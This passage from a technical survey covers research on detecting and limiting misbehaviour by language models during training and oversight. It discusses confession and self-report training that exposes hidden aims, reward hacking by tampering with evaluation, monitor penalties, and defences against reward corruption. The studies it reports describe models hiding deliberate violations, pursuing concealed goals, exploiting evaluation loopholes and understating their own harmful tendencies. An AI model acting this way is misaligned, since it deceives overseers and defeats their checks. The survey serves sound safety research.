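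The calculation treats all violations alike, although a model may disclose some kinds more readily than others. Suppose 45 of the 50 violations are accidents and five are deliberate cheating, and the model admits 40 of the accidents but none of the cheating. The disclosure rate is still 80%, and when the model reports no violation, the probability that one occurred still falls to 1.1%. But the probability of deliberate cheating rises slightly, from 0.50% to 0.53%. A disclosure rate measured mostly on accidents is therefore a poor guide to how often a model hides deliberate violations.

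### Training models to confess

The 4.4% that OpenAI reports for its confessions is the share of all cases, not of violations, in which the model broke instructions and didn't confess, so applying Bayes' rule also requires the violation rate. If the model broke instructions in half of all cases and falsely confessed in 2% of the cases where it complied, the absence of a confession would lower the probability of a violation from 50% to 8%. With a violation rate of 20% and the same rate of false confessions, the probability would fall from 20% to 5%.

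The reward model that grades the confession checks whether the confession lists every objective, analyses compliance accurately and mentions uncertainties. This grading doesn't need trusted labels of what the confessing model did. OpenAI assumes that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that the reward model would accept.

The experiment in which the model learned to write false word counts also tested this assumption, with the same weak grader scoring both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers got worse, as judged by a stronger evaluator, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly 100% of its failures. Admitting the hack was apparently the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Admitting a violation may not be the easiest way when the answer contains no evidence of it.

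Most of the missed violations came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't notice its mistake. The absence of a confession is therefore weak evidence about errors that the model can't recognise. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used little data and computation, and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) applied self-report fine-tuning to GPT-4.1, training it on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They tested it on four much longer tasks. In one, they told the model in the system prompt to tutor a user while also sending the user a suspicious link, and to keep this second aim confidential.

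The original model always denied having a hidden aim. After fine-tuning, it admitted the aim so reliably that detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the aim's details, depending on the task. The model still pursued the hidden aims as successfully as before.

Half the runs in the test had a hidden aim, which makes an admission look more conclusive than it would be in practice. The false positive rate was 0–1%. At a 1% rate, if only one agent in 1,000 had a hidden aim and the model always admitted it, an admitted aim would have a 9% chance of being real.

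What the model learned depended on small details of the training data. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, and not on the wrong answers before them, it revealed no details of its aims. The effect also mostly disappeared when the admissions matched the true answer but contradicted what the model believed. This suggests the training has to teach the model to report its own beliefs.

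Fine-tuning also lowered how often the model followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request, from 72% to 61%. Confessing meant disobeying the system prompt, so the model may confess more partly because it obeys system prompts less. The hidden aims also came from the prompt, and a model might be less able to describe an aim it acquired in training.

Both methods change the weights that produce the model's ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an add-on set of weights, which is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

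### Disclosure can change from one training run to the next

Most training rewards success at a task and ignores whether the model admits failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how such training affects these admissions. Their main task was Countdown, which requires combining four numbers to reach a target. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to report failed attempts, then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding only correct solutions, with no KL penalty. They repeated the GRPO stage 20 times with different random seeds.

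The 20 models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they disclosed ranged from 26% to 90%. A developer who looked only at task success could not tell which models disclosed more. In the earlier example with 5% violations, silence would lower the probability of a violation to 3.8% for the model that disclosed the least and 0.5% for the one that disclosed the most.

| Model and task | Runs | Problems solved | Failures disclosed |
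|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, asked to report in the prompt | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

The 32B figures for disclosure come from a conservative automatic detector; blind readings of the outputs gave a range of 17–100%. The spread also appeared on a second task (finding the shortest path through a network) and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though that model's task success also varied more. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show a large spread.

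Training did not push disclosure steadily down. In the main experiment the average went from 68% to 63%, with ten runs ending above the starting point and ten below. Feng and colleagues tested several possible causes of the spread:

- **Rounding.** They kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the software split each batch, which alters tiny rounding errors. Across six such settings, disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating one setting exactly gave an identical model every time.
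- **Later chance.** They restored one run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling. Disclosure ended anywhere between 11% and 88%. This was the widest spread in eight such tests.
- **Blame for the whole answer.** GRPO gives every word of a failed answer the same negative advantage, including the words that admit the failure. Shielding those words raised disclosure by 19 points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but larger tests did not show that it reliably reduced the spread.
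- **A weak rule.** They taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when. Its frequency later ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to write it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

The last result suggests that the problem extends beyond honesty. Training can let any behaviour drift if the reward ignores it and the prompt doesn't clearly call for it.

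Knowing about an error also doesn't guarantee that a model will disclose it. The models nearly always reached a point where a report could begin, but often didn't begin one. Inserting the blank line that had preceded reports in the training data made admissions more frequent and more consistent, but telling the model that a verifier had found its attempt incorrect didn't make them more consistent.

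As a remedy, Feng and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its starting policy, but only on failed answers that were in the required format. The standard deviation of disclosure across runs fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points, but task success also fell. Slower learning explains part of the drop in standard deviation, since ordinary runs with similar task success had a standard deviation of 13.9 points. In 19 pairs of runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points and task success rose by 7 points.

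The penalty preserves a model's existing reporting habit, so it wouldn't create one. Rewarding disclosure directly can make disclosure more frequent, but only while the model still discloses sometimes, because training can't reinforce behavior that never appears in the samples.

### Predictions of future conduct

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model's predictions about itself contain anything specific to that model. They measured 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviors such as giving in to pushback and lying under pressure, then compared several ways of predicting how often each model would do these things in different situations.

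| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
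| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. It was also more biased, because the models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Larger models did not clearly do better. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described how it behaved before fine-tuning. If an auditor can't test a model directly, measurements of similar models are probably a better guide to its behaviour than its own predictions.

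Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested narrower predictions, such as whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. In one case, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's answer to a school maths problem from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, but the model predicted no change. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of standard functions. The code did so in one of five samples, so the prediction scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or 0.48.

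A model can score well at predicting its own behaviour without self-knowledge. If its answers change in only 5% of cases, it can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only the model's overall rates. By this measure, current models have some skill at predicting themselves, and reinforcement learning improved it in three model families. But the trained Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, so the gains needn't come from special access to the model's own workings.

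Explanations of a particular decision look more useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave a second model a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, such as the same patient at a different age. The second model then predicted the first model's answer to the similar question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

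$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Across 18 models, seeing a model's explanations of its own answers removed between 11% and 37% of the errors in predicting its behavior. Raising accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, removes 25% of errors. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations help people predict a model's behavior too, though the benefit varied with the choice of test questions.

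Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These results don't settle whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of one decision on a very similar case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations, which a model may have no way to look up. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a more direct test, checking whether a model's decision and its report rely on the same internal computations. In the meantime, an auditor can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by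 changing the factor the model named.

### Traits and aims

Personality questionnaires are an easy way to ask a model about its traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a standard Big Five questionnaire with questions about specific intentions, such as how carefully the model meant to play a card game. They tested 11 models on four tasks under varied settings.

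When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers about intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, except on implicit bias. Big Five personality scores predicted almost nothing about behaviour. The table shows the correlations between answers to the specific questions and behaviour.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
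| Giving in to group pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The correlation for group pressure disappeared because the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour. The models gave similar answers in both set-ups, but behaved differently when those answers were no longer in their context. For implicit bias, the correlation was stable but had the wrong sign, since stronger intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped responses.

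Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-description and behaviour across separate conversations. Giving the models a persona made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not make their behaviour match. An auditor should therefore ask about a specific behaviour and observe it in a separate conversation. A stable correlation is informative even if it is negative, but the auditor has to measure its sign first.

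### When the model's own opinion becomes the reward

Some developers train models on problems without an answer key by using the model's own opinion as the reward. One method samples several answers and rewards those that match the most common one. Another rewards the model for high confidence. Unlike the Brier score, neither method compares the model's opinion with an outcome, so a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as an equally confident right one.

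Majority voting can work well at first even when the majority is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to a question, and two of them are 12 while the other six all differ from each other. The vote picks 12, so two answers wrongly receive a reward and six correctly receive none. Training makes 12 more common, until all eight answers are 12 and all eight rewards are wrong. By then, the average reward has risen from 0.25 to 1.

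He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that this sharpening follows from the mathematics of the reward. With a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the current policy, the best policy in each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose β is 0.5 and a model answers 12 in 60% of its attempts and 13, the correct answer, in the rest. The share of 12 would rise to 92% after one full round and 99% after two. Real training moves in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round.

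They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems with five rewards of this kind. With majority voting, accuracy at first matched or beat that from training with correct answers, but later fell while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

The other rewards failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole output led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

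He and colleagues also trained on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding low uncertainty. For 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

Majority voting didn't collapse with small training sets of 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. Accuracy on other problems improved even when the model's majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems. The researchers think a small set changes the model's behaviour on those problems without much affecting its behaviour on others, and they measured a smaller shift from the original policy. This makes the method safer for adapting a model to a few test problems than for general training.

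Average accuracy can also hide losses. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, training on majority votes made three models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learn to solve only 0.7% new ones, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Outside checks help even when they are sparse or imprecise. In the survey's examples, accepting the majority answer only when the proof checker Lean confirmed it gave one model an average score of 35.40, compared with 35.56 with an answer key. Obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. A unanimous answer may need a label more than a close vote does, because the votes would give no sign that it was wrong.

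In another study, giving extra weight to the answers a checker accepted beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, although only 25–39% of the accepted answers were correct. Discarding every answer the checker rejected made results worse.

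## Using an unreliable signal in a training update

When a monitor flags an output, or the model admits to a shortcut, the developer must decide how that output should affect the next update. Dropping the output is one option. The right choice depends on how often the flag is wrong and whether the policy could learn to avoid being flagged.

### Five ways to treat a doubtful sample

In the running example, 310 of 1,000 programs pass the tests. Of these, 240 are correct and 70 use the default-value trick. Suppose a monitor reads the 310 programs and flags 104, of which 56 use the trick and 48 are correct. Only 54% of the flagged programs are therefore wrong. The developer can use the flagged programs' scores unchanged, give those scores less weight, drop them, penalise the programs, or pay for better labels. The table shows how strongly each choice pushes the policy towards each kind of program,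 calculated as in the section on random and exploitable errors.

| Treatment of flagged programs | Correct | Wrong, with the trick | Wrong, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the score | +0.147 | +0.048 | −0.195 |
| Halve the weight | +0.141 | +0.031 | −0.171 |
| Drop | +0.134 | +0.011 | −0.145 |
| Penalise (reward of 0) | +0.130 | 0.000 | −0.130 |
| Penalise (reward of −1) | +0.113 | −0.049 | −0.064 |
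| Buy a trusted label | +0.164 | −0.004 | −0.160 |

Using the scores unchanged takes no extra work, and it is reasonable when the errors are random, because they don't change the direction of the average update. A developer who doesn't trust the monitor much can halve the scores' weight as a compromise.

Dropping the flagged programs removes most of the reward for the trick but doesn't discourage it. The 14 programs that escape the monitor all pass, while only 76% of the remaining correct programs do, so the policy would still eventually favor the trick. A large enough penalty discourages the trick, but it also applies to 48 correct programs, and the policy learns less about programming.

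Trusted labels give the strongest push towards correct programs, but they are expensive. At this rate, a run of 200 steps with 256 programs each would need about 5,300 of them. Labelling every program in some steps instead may take even more labels, since Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect verifier on every second step to prevent their worst collapse.

### Penalties and screening in a benchmark

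Aria Wong's benchmark *Steering RL Training* (2025) compared penalties with screening, which means dropping the flagged outputs. It trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with GRPO for 200 steps. A correct program earned 3 points and correct formatting earned half a point. The training environment had a loophole that let a program interfere with its own evaluation. Nobody told the model about the loophole, and before training it tried to exploit it in only 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run. The trained models then exploited it in 79% of evaluations, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also tried to interfere with the evaluation.

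Wong tested five monitors, with three runs for each combination of monitor and intervention. One monitor was perfect, and two were copies of it with 10% and 30% of their verdicts flipped at random. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fifth was Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge. A flagged program either lost 3 points or was left out of the update.

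With the perfect monitor, both interventions worked. Models trained with the penalty almost never exploited the loophole, and those trained with screening did so 0.9% of the time. Both groups also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which Wong could not fully explain. The remaining exploits under screening probably came from correct programs that also contained attempts to interfere. The monitor didn't flag these programs, so such attempts kept becoming more common, and some full exploits increased with them.

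With imperfect monitors, penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening. The rate of exploitation exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. With the judge, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking. However, screening did less harm to learning. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Wrongly dropping a program only shrinks the batch, whereas wrongly penalising one teaches the policy to avoid good code.

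Wong saw screening fail when a monitor flagged more than half of the outputs. Correct programs were rare, so the few exploits the monitor missed made up much of what remained and spread within a few training steps.

Penalties failed when they were too small. Suppose the monitor catches a share d of exploits and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and the model solves a share s of the problems honestly. With a penalty of P points, the average rewards are

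$$\text{exploit: } 3.5 - dP \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3s - fP$$

An honest attempt therefore pays more when

$$J \times P > 3\,(1-s)$$

where J is the monitor's Youden index, d − f. The benchmark's penalty was 3, so J had to exceed 1 − s. The monitor with 10% random errors has a J of 0.8, which is enough once the model solves more than 20% of the problems. On problems that it never solves, an exploit earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt 0.2. Raising the penalty to 4, as Wong suggests, changes these to −0.1 and 0.1, but each false alarm then costs more too.

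By the same formula, the monitor with 30% random errors (J = 0.4) should have failed unless the model solved 60% of the problems. Yet the only penalty run in which hacking took hold used the more accurate monitor. The 200 steps may have been too few for the exploit to spread, or the runs may have avoided it by chance.

The benchmark also included inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the exploit and the developer removes the request afterwards. The developer hopes the model will link the exploit to the request and stop using it when the request is gone. Some runs ended with little hacking, but in others the model learned the exploit almost completely.

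### Which monitor errors matter

Most surprisingly, none of the three runs with a probe penalty learned to hack, and none contained more than three exploits, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training. With the 90% accurate monitor, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. Wong suggests that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking.

Accuracy is a misleading way to compare these monitors, because it combines missed exploits with false alarms. The runs with the probe contained almost no exploits, so nearly all of its errors must have been false alarms, and its 80% accuracy is little evidence of how many exploits it would miss. The judge was right only about half of the time during training, but it caught 85–95% of exploits, and its penalties still gave some protection. The models trained with it learned less about programming. Missed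 exploits seem to affect whether hacking spreads, while false alarms seem to affect how much the model learns.

Three runs are too few to rank the monitors. If every penalty run had a one-in-three chance of ending in hacking, all three would still be clean 30% of the time.

A larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), suggested the opposite. It trained the same model for up to 400 steps, with ten runs per condition. Monitors with random errors, at 90% or 70% accuracy, matched or beat probes and judges that had been at least as accurate before training. In most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty, the model still learned to hack. Random errors lower the average reward of every exploit equally, while systematic errors can leave some exploits unpunished. Accuracy before training was therefore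 a poor guide to how well a monitor would work.

The probes in the two studies also had different training data. In the 2025 benchmark, the probe had learned from examples of this exploit, while the main probes in the follow-up had learned from other tasks. When Wong and colleagues built a probe from the outputs of three unprotected runs, it suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. The probe's early success may therefore be due more to its training data than to the kind of errors it made.

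Adding easier problems also reduced hacking, as the formula predicts, because an honest attempt then earns more reward. In two other environments, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis or by inventing facts for a biography. Better-designed interventions sometimes reduced hacking in these environments to its level before training.

### Policy filtration

A reward model's scores may indicate which samples to keep. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, had a model write ten programs for each of 164 problems and compared the reward model's scores with the test results. The scores were reliable indicators of correctness only when they were high or low, not when they were in the middle.

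Their method, policy filtration, generates several answers to each prompt, ranks them by score and trains on only some of them. One version trains on the best answer half the time and on a random other answer the rest of the time. Another alternates between the best and the worst. To choose a version before training, they calculate R², the share of the variation in true quality that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. A value of 1 means a perfect fit. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO.

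| Answers used for training | R² | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| All | 0.89 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Best only | 0.45 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Best and random | 0.92 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best and worst | 0.95 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Training on only the best answers lost most of the gain. Reinforcement learning needs bad answers to compare with good ones, and the top score is also the most likely to be partly due to luck.

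The benefit of the other two filters is less certain. HumanEval has 164 problems and the LeetCode set 160, so each score has a standard error of three or four points. Each score is also the best of five checkpoints. In a broader test with a different model, filtering improved logic, knowledge and instruction following by about two points but made no difference to code.

It is also unclear whether the filters work by removing noise. Keeping only the highest and lowest scores widens their spread, which raises R² even if every score is equally noisy. Filtration still raised accuracy on one set of maths problems from 82.1% to 83.8% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward model with a program that checks final answers against an answer key. Contrast between good and bad answers may explain part of the improvement.

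Policy filtration assumes that the reward model errs mainly in the middle of its range. An exploit that earns a very high score breaks this assumption, so the filter keeps that answer and the policy trains on it more often. A developer can check for such exploits by labelling a sample of the current policy's highest-scoring outputs.

### SignCert-PO

The sign of an output's advantage determines whether an update makes the output more or less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces SignCert-PO, a method that gives an output less weight if a small change to the reward model would flip that sign.

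Most reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers, its features h, and then compute the score as a weighted sum of them with weights w. If h̄ is the average of the features over the group, an answer's advantage is w · (h − h̄). Changing the weights by a distance of at most ε can change this advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}$$

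and SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by

$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, and ε is 0.1. The first is at a distance of 2 from the group's average, so its Δ is 0.3, its weight is 0.67, and its advantage becomes 0.4. The second is at a distance of 12, so its Δ is 0.05, its weight is −1, and its advantage becomes −0.6. The second answer differs from the group mostly in ways the reward model doesn't score, so the method treats its high score as suspect.

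The weight can therefore reverse an update as well as shrink it. The software sets ε separately for each batch so that a chosen share of answers, 40% in one set of runs, falls below the threshold. A reversal can also make an unusual answer more likely even though the reward model gave it a low score.

Ono and colleagues measured true quality using a larger model as a stand-in for human judgment. The table shows how often this larger model preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person. The comparison methods were an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement, and two other methods that discourage the policy from relying on uncertain scores.

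| Task and model | Before | Ordinary training (Dr. GRPO) | Best rival | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
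| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO came first in five of six settings and added almost nothing to the training time. The largest gains came when the reward model was trained on little preference data. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because when the penalty was very small, the true reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and ordinary training.

The researchers chose every method's settings using the larger model's verdicts, which are also the measure they report. A developer without such a model would have to choose the settings some other way and might see smaller gains.

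The derivation assumes that the reward model's mistakes look like small changes to its final weights. In tests, Δ also predicted fairly well which signs would survive random changes to the whole model (a rank correlation of 0.72). But a reward model can be wrong in ways that survive such changes. If it has learned that long answers are better, a long answer may have a high Δ and keep nearly all of its undeserved advantage. The method also doesn't work for a test suite, which has no weights to change.

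### Why observed reward alone is not enough

Policy filtration and SignCert-PO both rely on an assumption about where the errors lie. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that some assumption is unavoidable. They consider an agent that moves between states and sees a reward in each one, which in some states differs from the true reward. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

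Suppose there are two states, and the agent observes a reward of 1 in state A and 0 in state B. These observations may be correct, or both may be wrong and the true rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it must behave the same way. If it spends a share p of its time in A, its average true reward is p in the first case and 1 − p in the second. In the worse case it gets at most 0.5, while an agent that knew the true rewards would get 1.

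The general proof uses the same pairing. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption makes the observations identical. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows which world it is in. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

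Limiting reward corruption does not guarantee that an agent will do well. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and does not try to maximise the observed reward itself. They assume that only a few states are corrupt, that good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state it likes. In the worst case, the agent still does almost as badly as possible, because after exploring it settles in whichever state its evidence favours, and nothing it can observe rules out that this state is corrupt.

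### Feedback about other states

The agent can learn about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the state inflates its own reward, the agent has no other feedback to check it against. Everitt and colleagues show that this problem becomes solvable if the agent can also receive feedback about a state from outside it, which they call decoupled feedback.

If at most q states give corrupt feedback, the agent can learn the true reward of a state when either of two conditions holds:

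- it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be safe
- it can observe that reward from more than 2q different states, so that a majority of the observations must be correct

With two corrupt states, for example, five observations are enough, because at least three of them are right and agree.

An occasional careful evaluation by a person, made where the agent can't affect the result, meets the safe-state condition. This is a strong reason to collect a few trusted labels instead of more scores from the same source.

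The majority condition is harder to meet with a panel of judges. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on the source of an observation, not on what is observed. If a program with the default-value trick fools every judge, the error depends on the program, so using five judges is no more accurate than using one.

### Choosing at random among good options

When extra feedback isn't available, an agent can limit the damage by not aiming for the highest score. Everitt and colleagues use Jessica Taylor's idea of a quantilising agent, which picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold δ.

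Let x be the share of states that are corrupt. The proof assumes that the agent can stay in any state, and that good states are common enough for at least a share 1 − δ of all states to exceed the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most x/(1 − δ). Any other choice yields a true reward of at least δ, so

$$\text{average true reward} \ge \delta\left(1 - \frac{x}{1-\delta}\right)$$

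The best threshold is 1 − √x, which gives

$$\text{regret} \le 1 - (1 - \sqrt{x})^2$$

| Share of corrupt states | Best threshold | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

An agent that always picks the highest observed reward can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid in which one square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, an ordinary learning agent earned a true reward of 0.01 on average, and quantilising agents earned 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, the quantilising agents earned 0.05 to 0.38. Results varied a lot between runs because each agent makes one random choice and keeps to it.

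Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally a random one still spends most of its time in the corrupt state. So does an agent that chooses among actions at random if most of them lead there.

In language-model training, the equivalent is to pick at random among the high-scoring outputs instead of always taking the top one. This works only while exploits are rare among those outputs. In the running example, the share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 23% to 59% as the policy learns the exploit, so training can make exploits too common for the method to be safe.

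### Decoupled approval

An agent may also be able to tamper with the feedback itself, for example by changing the file in which the software records its score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to this problem. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. The update uses the answer to change the probability of the action the agent asked about.

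Suppose the supervisor's honest rating is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating comes back.

| Action taken | Rating when asked about working | Rating when asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if both actions are equally likely | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the agent always asks about the action it has taken, so it receives a score of 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering raises the average scores for both actions equally, so the average for working remains 1 point higher.

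The proof is short. Write the observed rating as δ(k) + c, where k is the action the agent asks about and c is the corruption caused by the action it takes. The average update is

$$E[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)] = E[\delta(k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)] + E[c]\; E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k)]$$

The last term splits into a product because the policy picks the two actions independently. Its second factor is zero for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update. Individual updates, however, become noisier, as the ratings of 10 and 11 in the example suggest.

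Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples and can disturb the objects that store its feedback.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

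Most of the reduction in tampering came from using approval, even without decoupling. The supervisor's rating already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead for a chance to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The 6% that was left matches the rate for the agent with protected feedback, which had no incentive to tamper. Each figure averages two runs, and the standard agent's tampering rate varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

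The guarantee depends on two demanding assumptions. First, the supervisor must be able to judge actions that nobody has carried out. In the experiment, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards. Second, the corruption must add the same amount to every rating, whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may inflate only their own ratings. The default-value trick, for example, raises the score of only the program that contains it, so asking about a different program would not remove its advantage.

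### Keeping a held-out check

When a developer uses a signal as a penalty, it can lose its value as evidence, because training favours whatever the signal fails to flag. The developer therefore needs a held-out check, a trusted measurement that never enters the reward.

In the running example, the developer could set aside a second test suite and run it on 200 programs from each checkpoint. At the first audit, about 31% of programs would pass the training tests and 30% would pass the held-out tests. After the policy learns the trick, 59% would pass the training tests, but still only about 30% would pass the held-out tests. The gap would be clear because the margin of error on the held-out figure is 6 points, but a second suite that also accepted default values could hide it.

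A held-out check loses some of its independence each time it influences training. Suppose a developer saves 16 equally good checkpoints and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. With 200 programs per checkpoint, that score will be about 6 points too high. The same bias builds up more slowly if the developer changes the reward and retrains after every disappointing result. A final set of labelled programs that nobody looks at until the choices are made gives a fair estimate.

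Monitors can serve in this role too. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system. A developer with two good monitors could use one for the penalty and keep the other out of training, provided they don't miss the same things. A developer with only one must choose between a stronger training signal and a more trustworthy measurement afterwards.

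## Using an unreliable signal in an oversight decision

In oversight, the model isn't trained on the scores, so an error can't spread as it does in training. But blocking a harmless command still wastes somebody's time, and allowing a dangerous one may destroy their work. How to respond to a flag depends on how bad each of these mistakes would be and how likely the flag is to be right.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

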